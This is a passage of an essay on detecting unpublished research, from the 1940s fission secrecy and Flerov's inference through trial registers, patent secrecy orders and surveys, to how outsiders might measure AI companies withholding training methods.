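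The French refused, and Weart gathered several reasons from their later recollections. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a plan that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, an American news release had wrongly stated that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the main result.

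On 7 April the French submitted a paper estimating that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and published too.

One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. If six groups each independently have a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A field with several competing groups is therefore unlikely to fall silent unless someone organises the silence or the groups share a strong reason to stop publishing.

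### How Gregory Breit's committee censored fission papers

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began withholding their fission research, while Americans kept publishing theirs. The United States government had a committee on uranium, but as late as April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Some had already begun to, mostly at Szilard's urging.

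| Withheld result | Physicists | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations showing that a reactor would probably work | Szilard | February 1940 |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it can be used in a reactor | Herbert Anderson and Fermi | Spring 1940 |
| A reactor should turn common uranium into a new element that can undergo fission | Louis Turner | May 1940 |

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication, and their protests helped win support for a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun to promote.

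Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the American scientific academy. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. Committee members read each paper by mail, allowed harmless ones into print, and restricted the others to a small number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected their papers to be published eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Weart writes that within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government participation.

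The promise mattered because physicists build careers on publications. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet made a name. The plan needed only the editors' cooperation to stop a paper, whereas the 1939 plan had needed every laboratory to agree. By June 1940, German troops were defeating France, and many scientists who had opposed secrecy accepted it.

The committee's censorship covered later discoveries too. In December 1940, researchers in California discovered plutonium, the element Turner had predicted. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes how Glenn Seaborg's group sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war.

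Authors still wrote and submitted papers, so people inside this system, unlike journal readers, could have worked out what share were published.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, and Flerov trained as an air force engineer. He travelled to Kazan to give a seminar urging scientists to resume uranium research, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

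Georgii Flerov tried to keep up with foreign journals while in the armed forces. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that papers on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, had disappeared. He inferred that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, explained that Flerov had already tried and failed to persuade colleagues and officials to restart the research. Flerov became more determined when he found no new nuclear physics papers in American journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

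Soviet scientists may also have noticed a more specific gap. Igor Golovin was an assistant to Igor Kurchatov, the later leader of the Soviet bomb project. He recalled that no American had responded to the discovery of spontaneous fission. Golovin thought this helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb, according to a book by the American physicist Herbert York that Ptak quotes. A missing response to an important discovery can be more informative than a fall in the total number of papers, because a reader knows which laboratories would normally have tried to repeat the experiment. But Golovin was speaking years later, when everyone knew about the American bomb, and hindsight can easily make a clue seem clearer than it was.

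### What Flerov's letter did and did not cause

Popular accounts often exaggerate how complete the silence was. Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, describes Flerov searching journals such as *Physical Review Letters* and finding that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. The journal did not begin until 1958, and Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through. In some accounts, Stalin reads Flerov's letter and immediately orders a bomb.

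It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history published by the institute where Flerov had worked, reports that the fate of the original letters to the government is still unknown. One letter did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort. By his own account, Kaftanov had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered, so he was unusually well prepared to understand the warning.

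Soviet leaders also received warnings from other people. In February 1941, before the German invasion, Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, told the defence minister that recent papers, most of them foreign, suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Maslov based this conclusion on published papers rather than on the absence of papers.

Spies supplied more direct evidence. A Soviet agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a secret British report reached Moscow that October. The report, by a group of physicists called the MAUD Committee, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. It also proposed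 a way to produce the uranium and estimated how long the work would take.

Moscow therefore had a detailed report about six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, but did not act on it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. According to *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a journal review of Holloway's book, Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. Stalin also received intelligence about German work.

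On 28 September 1942, the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research. It gave the academy until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The project remained small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence reports awakened the Kremlin's interest. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Beria's warning and Flerov's letters came within a few months of each other, so the order of events cannot settle which led to Stalin's decision. But the intelligence was earlier and much more specific, so it is the better explanation. Flerov's letters may have helped to persuade Kaftanov and other scientists.

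His inference could also have served as a check on the spies' reports. Britain could have forged a report to deceive Beria, but it would have been much harder to persuade physicists across America to stop publishing in support of the deception. It is unclear whether Soviet officials reasoned this way.

### What made the silence noticeable

The first condition was a high rate of publication before the silence. By December 1939, when Turner reviewed the subject for other physicists, nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared in less than a year. If papers appear independently at a steady rate, and a reader expects λ of them over some period, the chance of seeing none is

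P(no papers) = e^(−λ)

where e is about 2.718. About 22 months passed between the *Physical Review* printing the Berkeley letter and Flerov writing to Stalin. The next table shows the chance of seeing no papers in that time at three much lower rates of publication.

| Usual rate | Papers expected in 22 months | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 22 | Less than one in a billion |
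| One every six months | 3.7 | 2.6% |
| One a year | 1.8 | 16% |

Some papers were still published, but a large drop would have been almost as noticeable as a complete absence. If a reader expected 22 papers, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about one in 65,000.

The same table suggests why a gap in publications can reveal a research programme but not a single method. A programme covers a whole field, which may produce dozens of papers a year. A single method may produce only one or two, so even a careful reader could easily attribute their absence to chance.

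Silence was also easier to detect because few groups worked on the most important problems and their members were well known. When the French showed that fission releases neutrons, only the Columbia physicists were doing a similar experiment. A reader who knew of Fermi, Anderson and Szilard could check whether they had moved to another subject or stopped publishing. In a field with thousands of authors, many would retire, change jobs or change subjects each year, so a few disappearances would mean little.

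Finally, physicists continued to publish on other subjects, so a reader could tell that the journals were still appearing and reaching the Soviet Union. But they published less on those subjects too. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

A reader should therefore compare the fall in fission papers with the fall in physics papers generally. If the number of issues is a fair guide, physics papers had fallen by about half, so a reader should have expected 11 fission papers rather than 22. The chance of seeing none would still have been about one in 60,000.

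TIME also reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. Anyone who read this knew, without counting papers, that American physicists were withholding work.

#### When silence would have been misleading

These calculations can rule out chance, but they cannot show why the papers stopped. The war affected physicists in different countries in different ways.

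- American physicists stopped publishing on fission, and the United States went on to build a bomb.
- German physicists withheld their papers too, but Germany essentially decided not to build a bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that its uranium project involved about 1,000 people in all.
- Soviet nuclear research almost stopped in June 1941. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had sent a journal the second part of a review of fission that year, but it did not appear until 1983.

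An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 could have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a secret bomb project, when its physicists were mostly working on other weapons and equipment. The German case shows a different weakness in this reasoning, since a very large programme and a fairly small one can produce similar silences.

### What the missing papers did not reveal

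Flerov could infer that Americans were doing secret work, but he could not learn how they planned to build a bomb. The clearest example of a method that stayed secret is the use of carbon in a nuclear reactor. Neutrons split uranium more easily when they move slowly, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, or the chain reaction will stop.

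In spring 1940, Anderson and Fermi found that carbon met this requirement. Szilard asked them not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. Fermi agreed only after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had refused to support secrecy in 1939, changed his mind and asked him to keep the measurement secret.

Later that year, German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It could have corrected an important mistake, but its effect on the war is hard to know because Germany would have faced many other obstacles.

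Soviet physicists did not settle on carbon at first either. Дьяков and Гуревич write that in 1940 Kurchatov suggested both graphite (a form of carbon) and heavy water (which contains deuterium) for use in reactors. But his assessment that November of how to achieve a chain reaction concentrated on heavy water. He later learned about the American uranium and graphite system and adopted it.

Noticing that Fermi had published nothing on carbon would not have helped the Germans, because under a rule that covered all results he would have published neither a good result nor a bad one. If American physicists had published their failures and withheld only their successes, readers who knew this could have taken silence about carbon as a sign that it worked. Withholding everything on a subject makes a programme easier to notice, but it better hides which methods worked.

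Soviet scientists learned different things from published papers, missing papers and spies.

| Source of information | What it told them |
|---|---|
| Published papers | A chain reaction might be possible, and how to begin calculating the amount of uranium needed |
| Missing papers | American physicists were probably working in secret |
| The British MAUD report | A bomb was feasible, with an estimate of the uranium required and a way to enrich it |
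| Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos | How to detonate a plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions |

The first row includes a paper by Peierls on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Zeldovich and Khariton used this paper to work out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Soviet physicists therefore learned more about methods from this one published paper than from all the missing ones. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch also used the paper as the basis for the secret memorandum that led to the British project. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published the paper.

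Fuchs's information went much further. Plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously, which would make a simple bomb go off too early. Fuchs described implosion, which avoids this by using explosives around the plutonium to compress it very quickly. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was broadly a copy of the American design. Khariton's team still had to check everything, Peierls explained in The New York Review of Books, because they could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

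### Looking for undeclared nuclear work in publications

Publications can also help to find secret nuclear work today. Through its safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. After inspectors uncovered a secret programme in Iraq in 1991, the agency widened its checks beyond the sites that countries declare. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement, countries also declare certain research on making and processing nuclear fuel, even when it involves no nuclear material. IAEA analysts compare these declarations with other information, including scientific papers.

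Inspectors using this approach mainly look for papers that should not exist if a country's declaration is complete. Suppose a country declares no research on uranium enrichment, but engineers at one of its institutes publish a paper on the rotors of enrichment centrifuges. The paper names a place, some people and a technique, so inspectors know what to ask about. A missing paper gives them much less to follow up. A government that controls its researchers' publications can keep such papers from appearing, but this may leave a gap in the record that is itself evidence.

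Both approaches face the problem that secret programmes are rare. Imagine a system that monitors 100 countries, two of which have a secret programme. It detects 80% of the programmes and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other countries. On average it gives

- 2 × 80% = 1.6 correct alerts
- 98 × 10% = 9.8 false alarms

Only 1.6 of the 11.4 alerts, or 14%, would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about one and raise the proportion of correct alerts to 62%. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why most of a system's alerts can be false even if it detects most programmes.

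A system based on missing papers could raise false alarms for ordinary reasons. A laboratory may lose its funding, a leading scientist may retire, or a catalogue may stop recording authors' employers. Analysts could rule out some of these by checking whether the same people still publish on other subjects and whether similar laboratories have also stopped publishing. For the rest, they would need information from inside the country. The IAEA can ask a government for an explanation or request access to a site, whereas Flerov had only the journals and his knowledge of the field.

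## How medicine, patent offices and economists measured what went unpublished

Flerov could tell that papers were missing, but he had no count of the research behind them. People in other fields have counted, or at least estimated, unpublished research using records that do not depend on publication. Medicine has public registers that list clinical trials before anyone knows the results. The American government kept files on thousands of inventions that it ordered people to keep secret during the Second World War. Social scientists have asked researchers what they withhold, and economists have compared companies' papers with their research spending, patents and market value.

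### Listing trials before anyone knows the results

Without a register of clinical trials, a drug company or university that dislikes a trial's result can choose not to report it, and outsiders may not find out that the trial took place.

A register prevents this if sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, have to enter their trials early enough. A 2007 American law and a later regulation set two deadlines, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The sponsor must register a trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must then post a summary of the results within 12 months after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome.

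In the formula N = R × p, the register supplies R. The published share, p, is the share of trials past the deadline that have results, and anyone can look up the trials without results and their sponsors. A sponsor can't improve its record by registering only its successes, because it has to register trials before it knows which will succeed.

Researchers have built websites called trackers that update this share regularly. In September 2019, sponsors had submitted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials past the American deadline, but for only 41% within the year that the law allows. The share with results may have risen a little since then. The American drug regulator found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law, which leaves about 70% with results (FDA, 2026).

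Reporting improved much more in Europe. In January 2018, 49.5% of the more than 7,200 trials whose results were due had them on the EU register (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2021, *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*). By March 2024, the figure was just under 85% (DeVito, 2024, *New study*). DeVito, who worked on the EU tracker, says the tracker led to hearings in Britain and an international campaign for better reporting.

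The EU then introduced a new register under a law that came into force in 2022. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes an early check of it. Of 234 trials that were due to report, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had made no substantive results public. In total, 58% had reported results, which is far below 85% but not necessarily a decline, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first trials on the new register have had less time to report late, and the new study applied strict standards. For example, it counted a missing lay summary, or a summary that omitted the number of participants, as a failure, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026).

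#### Where to look for the results

Companies look more open than universities in trial registers and less open in journals. In January 2018, the EU register had results for 68% of the company trials whose results were due, but only 11% of those from other sponsors. Cochrane's 2024 review *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* combined 204 studies covering 165,135 trials and found that 53% of the trials had appeared in a journal. The odds of publication were about twice as high for trials with government or university funding as for those with company funding.

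One plausible reason is that university researchers need journal papers for their careers, while drug companies employ staff to meet legal requirements. Whatever the reason, counting only journal papers would make companies seem more secretive than they are. This supports Ghosh's objection that a study of AI start-ups should have looked beyond papers.

DeVito and colleagues measured how much a search of a single source can miss. They randomly sampled 500 European trials that had ended, or probably had, and searched three registers and the medical literature for results.

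| Where they looked | Share of trials with results |
|---|---|
| Journals | 59% |
| The EU register | 53% |
| Anywhere | 77% |

An analyst who searched only journals would have thought that 41% of trials had no public results, when the true figure was 23%.

#### Gaps in the registers

A register can be incomplete because it relies on sponsors to enter the information. EU TrialsTracker counts a trial's results as due one year after the end date on the register, so a sponsor that never enters an end date can keep the trial out of the count of those due to report.

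The law may also cover very few of the relevant trials. ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 500,000 studies, but most are exempt, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. The exemptions include early safety trials of drugs and studies that only observe patients. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, 1,468 trials that had ended more than 13 months earlier still had no results on the site. The American law, as the tracker then applied it, required results for only four of them. A court had ruled that February that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, so the true number was probably higher.

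### What the reporting law changed

Improvement was most striking in the trials that companies used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials that the 2007 law covered with earlier trials that it did not cover.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
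| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results on the register | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| Of these, unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| Of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

These companies had an unusually strong reason to comply because they needed the regulator to approve their drugs. Sponsors in general missed the deadline for most trials covered by the same law. Six trials without a positive result are also too few to show that such trials are now reliably published in journals.

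Enforcement has been mild. The FDA can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), but in March 2026 it instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). European regulators have promised to publish the number of trials with results in their quarterly reports by the end of 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network*.

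### What the missing trials had found

A register shows which results are missing, but not what they were. To find out, researchers have used the FDA's files. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those that failed, and the FDA's reviews of approved drugs are public.

For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, the files describe 74 trials. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* counts 23 unpublished trials in total, so 22 of the other 36 were unpublished. The regulator had therefore judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive (73%), compared with 38 of all 74 (51%).

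Doctors reading the journals would have seen a success rate even higher than 73%, because some papers presented failures as successes, for example by opening with a more favourable result than the one the trial was designed to test. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) therefore counted a trial as transparently reported only if the published conclusion agreed with the regulator's. Only 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs met this standard, compared with 7 of 15 (47%) for four newer drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Five of the other eight were unpublished trials of a single drug, vilazodone.

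Selective publication made the drugs seem to work better than they did. For the newer drugs, the average benefit over a placebo was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. The difference was twice as large for the older drugs, at 0.10.

Selective publication extends beyond antidepressant trials. Cochrane found that the odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for trials with positive results as for the rest. At that ratio, if journals published half of the negative trials, they would publish 73% of the positive ones.

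Medical journals make treatments look better than they are, but in AI the bias probably runs the other way. Companies often gain little from publishing an advance, as Nur Ahmed pointed out, so AI papers may make the companies' methods look less advanced than they are.

### What AI has in place of a trial register

The ICLR conference's public record of submissions is slightly similar to a trial register. It includes rejected papers, so outsiders can count them as well as the accepted ones. But researchers submit a paper after they know the result, and a company that wants to keep a method secret can choose not to submit it. Epoch AI's list of notable models has a similar weakness, because Epoch usually adds a model after its developer has announced it.

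A register of AI training runs could record work before the result is clear, but training runs differ from clinical trials in ways that matter for finding withheld methods. A trial has a main question, a start date and an end date. AI researchers may arrive at a method through hundreds of small experiments, with no obvious moment to register it. A large training run may also combine many new techniques, and its entry would not show which ones worked.

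AI has only a partial equivalent of the FDA's files. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and give regulators the documentation on request. This covers models that companies put on the European market, so a regulator would not automatically learn about a technique used only in a company's internal models. The documentation is also not public, unlike the FDA's reviews.

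### Inventions that the American government sealed

In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to officials from the armed forces and other wartime agencies, and one agency's recommendation was enough for an order. The order stopped the office from granting a patent and forbade the inventor to tell anyone about the invention. From August 1941, an inventor who disclosed it anyway risked two years in prison.

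Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, studied the programme using the surviving files. The Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, including 3,508 in 1943, the peak year. In the fields where orders were most common, which included radar and synthetic rubber, officials sealed about half of all applications in 1942 and 1943.

The government cancelled nearly all the orders in November 1945. Gross identified 8,475 of the sealed applications, about three-quarters of the total, in agency archives and matched 6,352 of them to patents granted by 1979.

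#### How Gross compared sealed and unsealed patents

Officials tended to seal the more important inventions, so a simple comparison of sealed patents with others would have been misleading. Sealed patents later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. If AI companies choose what to withhold in a similar way, the unpublished methods will be better on average than the published ones.

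Gross instead compared longer periods of secrecy with shorter ones. Since most orders ended at the same time, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from early 1945 only for months. Gross measured how sealed patents differed from unsealed ones in the same field and year, and checked whether that difference changed between 1940 and 1945. Gross also compared the sealed patents with about 13,100 that officials had considered sealing but left open.

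The study looked for effects in four places.

- **Later patents.** Among inventors without government research contracts, a sealed patent from 1945 was about 15% more likely to receive a later citation than one from 1940. Patents that officials had considered but left open showed no such pattern.
- **The vocabulary of patents.** Gross found 1,129 word stems that first appeared in patent titles between July 1940 and June 1945, nearly 100 of them in sealed patents. Later patents made less use of stems from inventions sealed in 1940 than of those sealed in 1943 and 1944, after allowing for the general trend.
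- **Products.** About 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont. Almost none of the terms from sealed patents did in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.
- **Books.** In Google's collection of scanned books, words from sealed patents were no more common than words from other patents before 1945. Their use then rose sharply and stayed higher.

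A further check on the citations supports the view that secrecy caused the difference. Inventors knew about their own sealed work, so secrecy should not have stopped them from building on it, and Gross found no effect on citations from an owner's later patents to its earlier ones. Gross also found no effect for government contractors, possibly because they could share secrets with one another. Oil companies, for instance, had permits to exchange information.

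The evidence from books is harder to interpret. The timing is consistent with secrecy orders having kept these technologies out of public view, but many other wartime restrictions also ended in 1945, so it can't separate the effect of the orders from that of the rest of wartime security. The sealed inventions were also more important to begin with, so people might have written more about them anyway.

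#### Why AI leaves no such file

Gross's method depends on inventors having described their work to the Patent Office before officials sealed their applications. AI companies have little reason to file such applications for training techniques. A patent would be hard to enforce, because a rival could use the technique in private and the finished model would usually not reveal it. Companies can instead keep the technique as a trade secret, which requires no filing.

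The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders, but rarely. It issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, when inventors filed nearly 5.8 million applications. In 2018, 5,792 orders were in force. An order on an AI invention would show that the government wanted secrecy, but it would not measure what companies withhold by choice.

The closest equivalent is probably inside AI companies. If Google DeepMind reviews papers and delays some of them, as the Financial Times reported, it presumably has a record of what researchers submitted and what managers held back. An analyst with that record could count the delayed papers and measure each delay. But companies have nothing like the order of November 1945, which opened the files all at once.

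Without a dated record, the vocabulary test would not work for AI either. A new term might spread quickly through AI papers because someone had just invented the technique, or because several companies had used it secretly for years. Outside researchers might also rediscover a withheld technique and give it another name.

### Asking scientists what they withhold

Surveys can cover work that was never recorded in any file. In 1994 and 1995, David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. They received 2,167 replies and published the results in 1997 as *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science*. About 20% of the scientists had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying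 for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. About 9% had refused to share results with another university scientist.

Campbell, Blumenthal and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with scientists at 100 universities. Of 2,893 eligible people, 1,849 replied, including 1,240 geneticists. *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002) reports what the geneticists said about requests for data, materials or further information on published research:

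- 47% of those who had made such requests had met with at least one refusal in the previous three years
- 12% said they had refused at least one request themselves.

It is tempting to conclude that most people who refuse requests don't admit it. But the two percentages would differ even if everyone told the truth, because one scientist with a popular dataset can refuse many people. Geneticists also reported that about 10% of all requests met with a refusal. If refusals were independent, someone who made six requests would have a

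1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

chance of at least one refusal. The 47% therefore doesn't require a large number of refusers. The gap could come from a few people who refused often, from scientists who forgot or hid their refusals, or from both.

The wording of the question also matters. When Blumenthal and colleagues asked about 13 kinds of withholding in the same survey, including leaving details out of a paper, 44% of the geneticists admitted to at least one. Of the geneticists who had intentionally withheld data on published work, 80% said they did so because producing the material took too much effort, and 53% because they were protecting their own ability to publish.

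#### A survey of AI researchers

Interviews with AI company employees, such as those behind the reports by Semafor and the Financial Times, can show that a company restricted publication, but not how many researchers it affected, because the interviewees are not a random sample. A survey could ask company researchers whether, in the past year, a manager had stopped or delayed a paper they wanted to publish. Repeating the question every year would produce a series that did not depend on what the companies published.

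Finding the right people to survey would be difficult. Blumenthal and Campbell could sample university faculty, but no public list covers the researchers at AI companies. A sample drawn from published papers would miss people who had stopped publishing, the group that matters most. Confidentiality agreements could also discourage honest answers, and a promise of anonymity may not reassure people when only five of them know about a technique.

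A method called randomised response offers some protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If q is the true share of people who would honestly say yes,

observed share of yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × q

so an observed 70% would mean that q is 40%. The price is precision. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

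The other half of Campbell's survey would be easier to copy, because academics who ask companies for details of published AI work have signed no agreement that stops them from reporting a refusal. Their answers would measure poor disclosure in published work but would miss methods that companies kept entirely secret, because academics can't ask about methods they have never heard of.

### Papers compared with what a company is worth

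The simplest comparison for companies is between their papers and their valuations. Before turning to AI start-ups, Ioannidis and colleagues made this comparison in a 2019 study of 47 biomedical start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited", usually by going public or being acquired.

The 18 current start-ups had published 425 papers, of which 34 (8%) were highly cited. The exited companies had published 413, of which 47 (11%) were highly cited, according to MedCity News' *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*. Healthcare Dive reports that two of the current start-ups, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, produced 196 of the 425 papers, and that ten of the 18 had no highly cited papers.

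These figures show that investors valued some health companies highly even though little public science supported the companies' claims. They don't show how much research the companies had done, since investors also pay for customers, software and expected growth. Citations are a poor measure of openness, because a paper can explain a method fully and still rarely be cited.

The same comparison is easy to make for AI companies, because their valuations and papers are often public, but it has the same weakness. Health companies at least must show their evidence to a regulator before selling a new drug.

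### Papers compared with research spending and patents

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, linked 452,297 papers to 4,608 American companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2006. Every company had spent money on research and development and held at least one patent, and 55% had published at least one paper.

Companies published less over time, but the size of the decline depends on which companies are compared.

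| Companies compared | Change in yearly papers per decade |
|---|---|
| All companies, allowing for industry | −20% |
| Companies that published at least once, allowing for industry | Almost −40% |
| The same publishing companies followed over time | About −20% |
| Companies already publishing in 1980–1985, followed over time | About −25% |

When Arora and colleagues follow the same companies over time, the fall among publishing companies shrinks by almost half, because many newcomers published little. The fixed panels in the transparency index had a similar effect. But established companies also cut back, from an average of about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. IBM's output fell from 1,212 papers in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

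#### Less science or less publishing

Arora and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to separate a fall in research from a rise in secrecy.

1. **Spending.** Figures from the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, show that the share of corporate research and development money going to research fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009. The rest went to development, which turns existing knowledge into products.
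2. **The kind of paper.** A company worried about secrets should hold back applied work first, since rivals can use it most easily. But papers in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential hardly changed. Arora and colleagues assume that the influential journals contain mostly basic research.
3. **Stock market value.** For established publishers, each paper in a company's accumulated stock went with about $900,000 of extra market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 by the end of the following decade. Had research simply become more expensive, or publishing more risky, an existing body of published science should have become harder to replace and therefore more valuable.
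4. **Takeovers.** In the earlier half of a sample of 26,884 takeovers, buyers paid about 1.7% more for a company with 10% more publications. In the later half, publications made almost no difference, although patents kept their value. A buyer that wanted scientific skill but disliked publishing should still have been willing to pay for it.

Arora and colleagues conclude that companies mainly did less science, because it had become less profitable for them, though they do not rule out that companies also became more secretive. Patents continued to cite scientific papers, so science was still useful. Companies may instead have relied more on universities and start-ups for it.

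The spending figures are the most convincing because they do not depend on papers, although companies decide for themselves what counts as research. The third and fourth tests are weaker than they look because both use published papers to measure scientific ability, and papers become a worse measure if companies withhold more.

For example, suppose that three companies produce 50, 100 and 150 useful results, and that investors value the companies accordingly. If each company publishes half its results, they publish 25, 50 and 75 papers, and the companies with more papers are worth more. If they instead publish 80%, 50% and 20%, they publish 40, 50 and 30 papers. The most valuable company now has the fewest papers, so papers seem to have lost their value even though the science is worth as much as before.

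A later study, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), adds a possible motive, the fear of helping rivals. It examined 800,000 papers by American companies from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when their own inventions used it and less when rivals' inventions did, and citations by rivals grew faster than companies' citations of their own papers. But it also measures research by counting papers, so companies that feared helping rivals may have kept some research secret instead of doing less of it.

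#### Applying the economists' tests to AI

Two of the four tests would be unreliable for AI, and the other two lack data. The test based on the kind of paper assumes that influential research has little immediate commercial value. That is often false in AI. Google's paper on the transformer, for example, was highly influential and became the basis of its competitors' products. A fall in influential papers by AI companies could therefore be a sign of secrecy. Patents are also a weaker comparison in AI, since companies have little reason to patent training techniques.

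The most useful missing figure is spending on AI research. Large listed companies report research and development spending for the whole business, which at Google includes search and phones. The total also combines work on new methods with product development, and computing for experiments with computing for the final training run. There is also no long series of AI takeovers in which what the buyer paid for staff, customers or chips can be separated from the rest of the price.

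Even rough figures on research spending would help show whether a drop in publication reflects a drop in research. When American companies published less after 1980, the share of their budgets that went to research was also falling, so doing less science could explain much of the decline. Frontier AI developers have been expanding quickly and using more computing power. If their research budgets are growing while they publish fewer papers on training methods, less research is unlikely to explain the drop.

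## Which measures can detect withheld methods in AI

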